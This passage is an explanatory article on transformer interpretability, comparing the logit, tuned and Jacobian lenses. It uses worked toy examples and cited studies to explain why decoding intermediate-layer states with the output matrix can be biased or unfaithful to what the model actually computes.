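# How Faithful Are Intermediate-Layer Decodings of Transformer Computation?

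## What a middle-layer readout is, and four things it might show

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Training ties only the last list directly to a prediction. The middle lists have no labels, so researchers have to decode them to learn what a model is computing before it answers.

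One family of decoding methods, the lenses, turns the numbers at a middle layer into a ranked list of words, called a readout. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post. The tuned lens followed in 2023, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Readouts from all three can look very much like a train of thought, but it is harder to establish whether they reflect the model's computation.

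### From text to the next word

The model first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it processes and generates. Common words are usually one token and rarer ones several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding matrix then assigns each token a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically in the thousands. The model keeps one such vector, called the residual stream, at every token position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it.

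A layer makes two additions, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current position and earlier ones, never later ones. A feedforward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at its own position. With $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the vector between the two additions,

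$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The state at layer 20 is therefore the original embedding plus everything the first twenty layers have added, and the final state is the same sum with more terms. A layer can cancel earlier content only by adding the negative of that content. Because the states all have the same number of dimensions, researchers can feed a middle-layer state into components built for the final state.

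That machinery is the model's output step, and it begins with normalisation. The classic version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and many later models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Either way the vector's overall size drops out and, roughly speaking, its direction is what remains. The unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$, then produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is an inner product between the normalised state and a vector belonging to that token, so a token scores high when the state points its way. This is why researchers speak of a concept's "direction". Finally the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

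$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which are positive, sum to one and keep the order of the logits.

Comparing a readout with the model's actual output takes a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$. The usual choice is the KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose a model ends with 80 per cent on "red" and 20 per cent on "orange", while a middle-layer readout splits evenly between them. The divergence of the readout from the output is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 in natural logarithms. With the two distributions in each other's places it comes to 0.22, so the order matters.

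### What the lenses have in common

Every lens takes the state $h$ at layer $\ell$, applies some map $M_\ell$ to it, and runs the model's own output step on the result:

$$\text{readout}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell(h))\big).$$

The lenses differ in the map they apply to $h$. The logit lens leaves $h$ unchanged, the tuned lens applies an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) fitted to the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens multiplies $h$ by a matrix that captures the layer's average first-order effect on the final layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the logit lens as a Jacobian lens whose matrix is the identity. These two lenses coincide at the last layer because no layers follow it.

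In a readout at layer 20 of a 60-layer model, the simple map $M_\ell$ replaces the remaining forty layers of attention and nonlinear processing, along with everything those layers would have fetched from other positions. The readout therefore depends on both the state and the map, and either may be the reason a word appears at the top of the list. The list is also limited to single tokens. On a question whose hidden step was "photosynthesis", the closest token Gurnee and colleagues got from the Jacobian lens was the fragment "phot".

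### One question, four claims

The 2026 post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". The natural way to complete it is to work out that the planet is Mars and then recall that Mars is red. "Mars" here is an intermediate, a concept that the model computes on the way to an answer and that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. A lens applied to a middle layer might rank "Mars" or "red" near the top. People use readouts like this to support four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

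| Claim | What it means for this question | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The state differs according to which planet the prompt picks out | Train a simple classifier on states from many prompts and try it on new ones |
| Predictive | The readout already ranks "red" first, as the final output will | Measure the KL divergence from the final output, or count how often the top words match |
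| Intermediate | The readout ranks "Mars" high | Collect questions with a known hidden step and count how often its name is among the top *k* words |
| Used | Later layers rely on Mars to arrive at "red" | Alter Mars in the state and see whether the answer changes |

In practice, a readout can support one of these claims without supporting the others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a question with these same steps. The top word in the Jacobian lens was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58 per cent of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent onward, with "Mars" only lower in the list, if at all.

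All three were decoding the same states. The tuned lens did best by the predictive standard because it gave the right answer earliest, but the model may not have reached "red" at that depth. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens picks up early signs of what *kind* of word is coming and then fills in the most likely word of that kind. Here the prompt calls for a colour, and red is a common one. Changing the prompt to the eighth planet would help test this. If the lens still gave "red" in the same layers when the model went on to answer "blue" for Neptune, then the original "red" did not depend on Mars.

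A lens can also fail to show information that is in the state. The R-lens is a Jacobian lens with a modified way of computing the matrix. The 2026 post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, on the token "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the ordinary Jacobian lens puts it below rank 1,000. Both lenses were applied to the same state, so the absence of "Mars" from a readout is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

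Presence is a weak claim. The state at the end of the Mars prompt may well hold traces of "planet", "fourth" and "Sun", and a powerful enough classifier could itself work out Mars from those, even if the model never does. This is why researchers prefer simple classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes a control in which researchers train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels and credit the state only with the accuracy beyond that. Even then, the information may be left over from earlier processing, and it may be that no later layer uses it.

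A model can use information that doesn't appear in a readout, and a readout can show a concept whose direction the model isn't using. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must be tracking their length somehow, but Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the Jacobian lens readouts while it did so. "Spanish" did appear in the readouts while the model was continuing a Spanish passage, yet the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the "Spanish" direction was swapped for the "French" one. The model still needed to know which language it was writing, so that knowledge must have reached the output by some path other than the direction the lens reads. Whether the model uses a concept is therefore a separate question from whether it uses the direction the lens has found for that concept, and we can't settle either from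 a readout.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from work on explaining language-processing systems. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on earlier work to separate two properties that researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) describes faithfulness in causal terms, as a match with the true causes of the output. A faithful lens readout therefore names what the model's later computation uses, so only the "used" claim, of the four, amounts to faithfulness.

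Readouts are unusually likely to seem plausible because they consist of ordinary words and are so numerous. Reading a twenty-token prompt at twenty-five layers yields five hundred ranked lists, and a person looking for a sensible train of thought has a fair chance of finding one in them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because someone who could tell whether an interpretation was right would already understand the model and not need the interpretation. They think a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

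Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached any answer.

They also warn against tests built on labels that people supply, because such labels reflect a human idea of what the model *ought* to do. This objection applies to tests with known intermediates, such as the Mars question. The experimenter decides in advance that the model should reach the answer through Mars, and counts a success when "Mars" appears. But a model might have absorbed "the fourth planet is red" as a single fact, and "Mars" might appear by association without contributing to the answer. The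 lens would still pass the test. Tests of this kind are far better than picking out attractive examples, because the experimenter fixes the target word before looking. However, they show only that a lens recovers the step a person would expect, not that the model used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any interpretation simplifies, so somebody can always find an input on which it departs from the model, and they call a strictly faithful method a "unicorn". They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A lens might be reliable on two-step factual questions in the upper half of one model and worthless in that model's first ten layers.

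### Reading a state and changing it

A lens works on a copy of the model's internal state, so applying it does not change the model's output. The readout is an observation, and it cannot by itself show whether later layers use what the lens decodes. Suppose two models are identical up to layer 20 and share the same output step, but the later layers of one rely on the Mars direction while those of the other ignore it. The logit lens at layer 20 gives the same readout for both, so it cannot tell them apart. The tuned and Jacobian lenses do take account of the later layers, since those layers shape the map each lens uses. But each map summarizes the later layers' effects over many texts, so it describes what a state like this tends to lead to, not what it led to on this prompt.

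An intervention is an experiment in which the researcher changes the state, lets the remaining layers run and compares the outputs. Lincroft and colleagues give a simple case of activation patching, in which a state from one run replaces the matching state in another. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally leads to "Rome". They took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then predicted "Paris". This shows that the state carried enough information to change the answer, but not that the decoded word was responsible, because the patch moved the entire vector of thousands of numbers and everything else it encoded.

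Narrower interventions test the decoded word more directly. Ablation removes one direction from the state, and a swap replaces one concept's direction with another's and leaves the rest alone. Neither method is foolproof. Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer after a removal does not prove that the model had no use for the information, because the model may have relied on another copy or another pathway. Removing a direction can also damage neighbouring concepts and spoil the answer for reasons unrelated to Mars. A swap makes such damage easier to recognise, because the experimenter predicts a specific new answer. If Neptune replaces Mars, a model that reasons through the planet should complete the sentence with "blue", a word that accidental damage would seldom produce.

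## The logit lens: decoding with the model's own output matrix

The logit lens is the simplest of the three lenses and the only one that needs no fitting. It decodes a middle layer as though it were the last, a method called "early exit decoding" on a Northeastern University course page.

### Deleting the later layers

The final state is any middle state plus everything the later layers add. Let $u_k$ stand for the total that layer $k$ adds, attention and MLP together, and let $L$ be the last layer. The model's final logits are then

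$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big),$$

which is exact whichever layer $\ell$ we start from. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by setting all the later updates to zero:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens at layer $\ell$ gives the output the model would produce without the layers after $\ell$. Models tolerate the loss of a single layer surprisingly well. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, by making one layer at a time pass its input on unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely worsened the model's predictions. But a logit lens at layer 10 removes 22 layers at once, and their small updates add up to a large one if they point the same way.

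Later layers might add roughly the same vector whatever the text, and the model can learn to rely on it. Their updates would then not average to zero over many prompts, so setting them to zero would introduce a systematic error. Middle-layer states would be off by that vector until the later layers added it. For this reason Belrose and colleagues call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of replacement value.

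The lens also assumes that a concept lies along the same direction at layer $\ell$ as at the output. But training requires states to align with the unembedding only at the end of the network. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation in later layers.

### A worked example

In a toy model, each state is a pair of numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding gives "red" the vector (2, 0), "Mars" the vector (0, 2) and "blue" the vector (−2, 0). The model is prompted for the colour of the fourth planet, and its state at a middle layer is (1, 7).

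The root mean square of this state is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so normalising it gives (0.2, 1.4). The inner products with the three token vectors give logits of 0.4 for "red", 2.8 for "Mars" and −0.4 for "blue". Their exponentials are 1.49, 16.44 and 0.67, which sum to about 18.61. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the first row of the table.

| State that the lens decodes | After normalisation | "red" | "Mars" | "blue" |
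|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| Final layer: (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 91% | 8% | under 1% |
| Middle layer in turned coordinates: (7, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

The later layers add (6, −6) between the first row and the second, adding the colour and removing most of the planet. If both assumptions hold, the lens works as intended, because it shows "Mars" before the model reaches "red". But the same readout is poor by the predictive standard, since its KL divergence from the final output is about 2.0 nats.

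Suppose the later layers add (6, −6) on every prompt, including prompts about baking bread. If final states average zero on the second coordinate, middle states must average 6 on it, and the lens will tend to favour "Mars" for almost any text. The 88 per cent would then be weak evidence that the model had identified a planet.

The third row violates the other assumption. The middle layer rotates its states 90 degrees clockwise, and the next layer rotates them back before doing anything else. The model's output stays the same, but the lens decodes (7, −1) and assigns "red" a probability of 96 per cent. This decoding is wrong, because the state mainly represents Mars, but it happens to match the model's final answer. A match with the final output therefore can't show that a lens has decoded the state correctly.

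### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The 2020 post that introduced the method, *interpreting GPT*, mostly concerns the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and, transposed, for the unembedding. Because this matrix relates states to tokens at both the input and the output, nostalgebraist tried using it to decode the intermediate states.

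The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses that converged on the final output, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, but the actual next word was "billion".

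Guesses like "oreceptor" seem plausible because they are wrong in a sensible way, but they prove little. A better check in the post tracks how high the model's final top token ranks at each earlier layer. The model's output determines this token, so the reader cannot choose it. By the middle layers, it usually ranked near the top, even where another token ranked first. This supports the "predictive" claim for GPT-2 on a few passages, but it doesn't show whether later layers used the early guesses.

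One of the examples also shows how much the lens can miss. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". The model must have had access to the earlier word to copy it, but at the position making the prediction, the token ranked low in the readouts until the very last layers.

In the post, nostalgebraist claimed that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. Measured by KL divergence, the readout after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input token. Based on this, nostalgebraist speculated that the model mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately converting each token into a guess about the next one and then refining the guess.

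Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, prompted a correction. KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, so a plot of divergence from the output can't show how far a state has moved from the input. At their suggestion, nostalgebraist also measured divergence from the input and ranked the input token at every layer. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often stayed ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000, higher than chance would put most of them, and the first "plasma" in the copying example kept its rank strikingly well. Early layers may preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but nostalgebraist noted that "G" and "PT", from the first "GPT" in the abstract, did not fit that explanation.

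The post also discusses why the lens should work at all. A model could rotate its states at every layer, with the same kind of rotation as in the third row of the table, and compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while being unreadable to the lens. Two features of training discourage this. Each layer adds its output to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing for it to learn. GPT-style training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These features give reason to expect roughly stable coordinates but do not guarantee them. They also did not explain everything in the plots, since they led nostalgebraist to expect early layers that resembled the input and a gradual changeover in the middle, which GPT-2 did not show.

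### The models on which it failed

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook applying the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with a design similar to GPT-3's. Belrose and colleagues report that the plain lens failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models in this notebook. The lens's earlier success therefore depended on something particular to GPT-2, not on properties shared by GPT models in general.

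The notebook also offered a repair. Instead of deleting all the later layers, it keeps the last one. With $F_L$ for the function that the last layer computes,

$$\text{logits}_\ell^{\text{ext}} = W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

This helps if the last layer is what aligns states with the unembedding, as a final layer that undid the quarter-turn would in the example above. But the readout then includes some of the model's later processing, so the last layer may be what put a word at the top of the list. The last layer also receives inputs unlike any in training, when its input always came from the layer just before it.

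nostalgebraist wrote that the new decoder dramatically helped with some models. Belrose and colleagues judged it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. They applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The readouts were uninterpretable before layer 21, so even the repaired lens was blind for about two thirds of the network.

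The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top-ranked token was often the *input* token, whereas GPT-2's readouts almost never resembled the input. After "The cat sat", for example, such a readout would rank "sat" first. This is plausible, since the state starts out as that token's embedding, but it isn't a prediction of the next word. Depending on the model, the top-ranked token can therefore be either a prediction or a remnant of the input, and we can't tell which from the readout alone.

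### Why a biased readout is not a belief

Even where the readouts made sense, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. To measure this, they averaged the probability that the lens gave each token $v$ over a large collection of texts, and did the same for the model's final output. They call the lens at layer $\ell$ unbiased if the two averages agree for every token:

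$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[q_\ell(v \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(v \mid x)\big],$$

where $q_\ell$ is the readout, $p$ is the final output and $x$ is the text so far. The size of the bias is the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions.

Bias is the part of a lens's error that remains after averaging over many prompts. A lens can diverge widely from the model's output on a single prompt and still be unbiased, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Even a useless lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would be unbiased.

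For GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the last layer kept, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Roughly speaking, the lens underestimated the probability of tokens the model typically predicts by a factor of 16 to 32 (2⁴ to 2⁵). On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Bias matters because people like to read a prediction trajectory, the sequence of readouts from the first layer to the last, as a record of the model's changing beliefs. The original post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. But biased readouts don't behave like rational beliefs, whose holder cannot predict which way they will move. Someone who expects to be 70 per cent confident of rain by this evening, averaged over everything they might learn before then, should already be 70 per cent confident.

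Suppose the final output gives "the" a probability of 5 per cent on average, while the readouts at layer 10 give it 1 per cent. Before seeing any prompt, we can predict that the probability of "the" will tend to rise after layer 10. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with a bet. An agent that set its odds by layer 10 would charge one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar whenever the next token is "the". If the final output is about right, each ticket is worth five cents, so a buyer could keep profiting as long as the agent kept selling.

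So when the decoded probability of "the" rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent on a particular prompt, the rise may have nothing to do with that prompt. It could come from the average updates that the later layers add on every text. The error may lie entirely in the decoder, so the bet does not prove that the model has irrational beliefs. Much of the error evidently was in the decoder, because Belrose and colleagues got far less bias from the same states when they put a trained map before the same output step.

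The argument applies less to comparisons within one layer. If "Mars" ranks much higher at layer 20 on a prompt about the fourth planet than on a matched prompt about the eighth, a constant preference for "Mars" at that layer cannot explain the difference. But bias could explain a difference between layers 10 and 20 on the same prompt, because it can vary by layer.

### The method in 2026

The lens's failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, which date from 2021 and 2022, do not settle how well it works on current models, but they do mean that users have to check it on each new model. The lens is still widely used. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes it as a standard readout, though one with a "well-documented failure at middle layers".

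The logit lens is appealing partly because it requires no fitting. The tuned and Jacobian lenses both estimate their maps from a collection of texts, and *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows on two models that the choice of texts can affect which tokens appear. This makes it harder to test whether a multilingual model works internally in English, because English tokens in the readout might be partly due to the texts used to fit the lens. The plain logit lens also has biases, but they come from the model.

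A more elaborate decoder also doesn't always change the result. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when an open model can help explain a closed one. It repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 new prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens mattered much, though this check used a single training run and only some layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who look for hidden behaviours by decoding the differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, found that the Jacobian lens did not always help where the logit lens already ranked the target word first.

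Researchers also use the unembedding to decode a single layer's contribution, $u_k$, instead of the whole state. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution. If the scale applied by the final normalisation is held fixed, the logits are a sum of such contributions, so each layer's share of the score for "red" is well defined. This share includes only the layer's direct effect, so a layer that writes "Mars" for a later layer to turn into "red" may have no share of the score for "red".

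People who use the logit lens now tend to acknowledge that it works poorly in early layers and work around this. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of what determines which script a model writes in, analyses only the last ten layers, where example readouts contain legible fragments of romanised words. This is a reasonable way to avoid noise, but it selects layers partly by whether their readouts look right to a person, and it leaves the earlier layers unexamined.

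*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the lens in a more favorable setting, looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers several times. It decodes the state at the end of each pass, so the output step always receives a state from the layer it normally reads. This makes the assumption of shared coordinates easier to accept. The tasks are artificial, and every correct intermediate has its own token, so the researchers know in advance what to look for. Even so, they treat a high score as evidence only about what the state represents, and they alter the states to find out whether the model uses that information.

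Researchers now routinely concede that decoded tokens show, at most, information that someone could recover from the state, as opposed to information the model uses, as Barez and colleagues write. People new to the method seem to reach the same conclusion quickly. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One of them entered the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly at several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw any firm general conclusion from this, though it could look as if the model had considered a stereotype and then dropped it. Several participants asked for a way to change a state and see whether the model used what the lens displayed. The PatchLens interface that followed lets users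 do this, as does *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer in which every cell of the layer-by-position grid is readable and editable.

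## Why one decoder does not fit every layer

The logit lens uses the same matrix at every depth, and its readouts are usually worst in the early and middle layers. The standard explanation is basis mismatch, meaning that the same concept lies along different directions in the middle of the network and at the output, so a decoder built for the output decodes it incorrectly in the middle. Other differences between layers can also make readouts inaccurate, and each needs a different fix.

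### The same planet in other coordinates

Training ties only the last layer's coordinates to the unembedding. A middle layer can use different coordinates as long as later layers undo the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues write that the network can still "rotate, amplify and mix" the information until the last layers.

Take states of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, and leave out normalisation for simplicity. The output direction for "Mars" is (1, 0) and the one for "red" is (0, 1). A middle layer uses coordinates turned a quarter of the way round, so it stores Mars along (0, 1) and red along (−1, 0). Once the model has identified the planet, its state at that layer is (0, 2). The unembedding gives this state a logit of 0 for "Mars" and 2 for "red", so the lens assigns "red" a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, although the state holds Mars and nothing else. Turning the state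 back before decoding it corrects the error:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Mars" now gets 0.88. The rotation added no information, because it is the same for every state at that layer. But it would make the last layer's readout wrong, since (0, 2) means "red" there and the rotation would change it to "Mars".

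Real models have thousands of dimensions, so a turned direction will rarely line up exactly with another word's vector. It is more likely to end up nearly at right angles to most token vectors, so small differences in score decide which tokens rank highest. This may be why mismatched layers so often produce fragments and nonsense instead of confident wrong answers.

### Why nearby layers stay readable

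Residual connections discourage abrupt turns in the state, which is why the logit lens works at any layer before the last. Turning (0, 2) into (2, 0) in one step requires adding (2, −2), a vector 1.4 times as long as the state itself. If nine layers each turn the state by ten degrees instead, each addition is only about a sixth as long as the state.

A gradual turn like this produces a familiar pattern. Nine layers before the end, the logit lens gives "Mars" 12 per cent. Five layers before the end it gives "Mars" 44 per cent, with "red" ahead, and three layers before the end it gives "Mars" 68 per cent. The state encoded Mars throughout and no layer changed it drastically, but someone reading the trajectory would conclude that the model's prediction switched from "red" to "Mars".

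*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, also attributes the shared coordinates to residual connections, and adds that they depend on where the model normalises. In a pre-LN transformer, each attention or feedforward block normalises only its own input, so the residual stream changes only by addition. A post-LN transformer normalises the stream after every addition. Each layer therefore rescales everything that earlier layers added, and a decoder for a middle layer must account for all the later normalisations. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit and tuned lenses are primarily meant for the pre-LN design, which is by far the more common in leading models.

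### Offsets, sizes and rogue dimensions

Adding a constant vector before decoding can correct for the later layers' average contribution, one source of the logit lens's bias, but it can't undo a rotation. In the example, adding (2, −2) correctly moves the Mars state from (0, 2) to (2, 0). But it also moves the middle layer's representation of red from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), which the lens again decodes as "Mars", with 88 per cent probability. Belrose and colleagues' correction therefore has two parts, a constant for the average contribution and a matrix for the change of coordinates.

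States also differ in size from layer to layer. The final normalisation removes this difference, so a small state can give as confident a readout as a large one. The states (0.1, 0) and (10, 0) both normalise to about (1.4, 0), and the lens gives "Mars" the same probability for each. If the later layers then add (0, 5), the first state points almost entirely at "red", while the second still favours "Mars". The confidence of an early readout is therefore a poor measure of how much the decoded content will count in the final sum.

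Normalisation causes more trouble when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In each of the two layers before that, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 per cent of the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) between randomly chosen words.

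Suppose a lens decoded a state with the proportions of that last XLNet layer. The one large coordinate raises the root mean square from about 0.77 to 6.5, so normalisation leaves every other coordinate about eight times smaller than it would be without the large one. If those other coordinates had put "Mars" two logits ahead of "red", that lead would shrink to about 0.24 and the probability of "Mars" would fall from 88 to 56 per cent. The large coordinate would also add fixed amounts to the logits, favouring the same tokens on every prompt. A model can learn to compensate for this at its last layer, but training does not push it to do so at a middle layer with different rogue dimensions, because the model never decodes there.

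Timkey and van Schijndel found that these large coordinates dominated similarity more than they dominated the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. However, Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing an outlier direction drastically reduced performance. For comparing states, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the coordinates instead of removing them. This means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely through its scale.

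### How far the layers drift apart

To see how much coordinates change in a real model, Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed a covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together across many tokens. They then measured the similarity of two such matrices $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},$$

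where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size. At first, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 swamped the comparison. With those removed, a smooth pattern emerged: the further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances. Belrose and colleagues also report that the final layer often differs sharply from the ones before it, which is bad news for a lens that treats every layer as though it were the final one.

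Covariance is only an indirect sign of basis mismatch. The similarity between two layers' covariances can fall because the same concepts have moved to new directions, or because the later layer represents different concepts. It can also stay high when the coordinates have rotated. If Mars and red vary equally and independently in the two-number example, the quarter-turn makes the lens's output wrong but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged.

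A second, more practical measurement is how well one layer's decoder works on other layers. The tuned lens has a separate affine map for each layer, called a translator, and Belrose and colleagues applied each translator to the states of other layers. The transfer penalty is how much higher the cross-entropy loss is there than on the translator's own layer. Penalties were small between neighbouring layers and tended to grow as covariances diverged. Across pairs of layers, the Spearman correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two measures rank the pairs in exactly opposite orders.

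This supports the drift account, but not conclusively. Distance between layers probably affects both quantities, so they could correlate strongly even if the change in covariance did not make the translators perform worse. The penalties also depended on the direction of transfer, which covariance similarity can't capture because it is the same both ways. They were larger when a translator moved from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than in the reverse direction. We would expect this if the translator had learned to rely on large coordinates that the other layer lacked.

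### How much a learned map recovers

If the middle layers are hard to decode mainly because their coordinates differ from the final layer's, a linear map fitted to each layer should make many of them readable. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports that, in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters, a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from about 0.05 to 0.08 with the raw unembedding to between 0.30 and 0.36. Most decodings still failed with the learned lens. The result comes from one training run of a small model with units designed to be easy to interpret, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

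The paper also decodes what individual layers write on the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the raw lens, nothing related to the completion appears before layer 9. With the learned lens, "worst" already appears in the feedforward output at layer 3, though only fifth, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and "opposite" ranks first at layer 5. The model may well set up an antonym at layer 5, but these results don't establish this, because the learned lens is trained to match the final output and may partly be predicting the answer itself.

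Results for individual units are more informative because they show the limits of the coordinate explanation. The raw lens decoded 38.7 per cent of the model's feedforward units to a recognisable category of words. The share rose to 65.3 per cent when units could be decoded in either raw or learned coordinates. Adding a second set of coordinates cannot lower the share, but the gains were concentrated in the middle layers, as the coordinate explanation predicts. In one layer, the share rose from 15 to 73 per cent.

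Neither decoder worked on about 35 per cent of the units. Units within a single layer did not all share one rotation, so a map fitted to most of a layer could make some previously readable units harder to read. In the last layer, only about 10 per cent of units were decodable. The learned map there was close to the identity, so rotation can't explain the low rate. The undecodable units there made small adjustments to many logits and did not promote any particular word, so a short list of tokens could not express their effect on the output.

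If a layer is unreadable, the model may not have computed the concept yet, may represent it in other coordinates, or may represent something with no corresponding token. The readout looks much the same in all three cases. Finding a simple decoder that works shows that the information was there, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it was absent.

### Image positions: the same states, different verdicts

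Models that process images are an unusually good test of this. In a common design, a vision encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image. A small adapter converts these vectors into the format of a language model's token embeddings, and the language model processes them like any other tokens. These positions contain no words, so a lens that returns "dog" at one of them can't be repeating the input token.

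The logit lens tends to make recognition look late. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), for example, its readouts at positions on a picture of a plate were uninformative in the early layers and gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. These readouts do not establish that the language model needs half its depth to recognise a plate.

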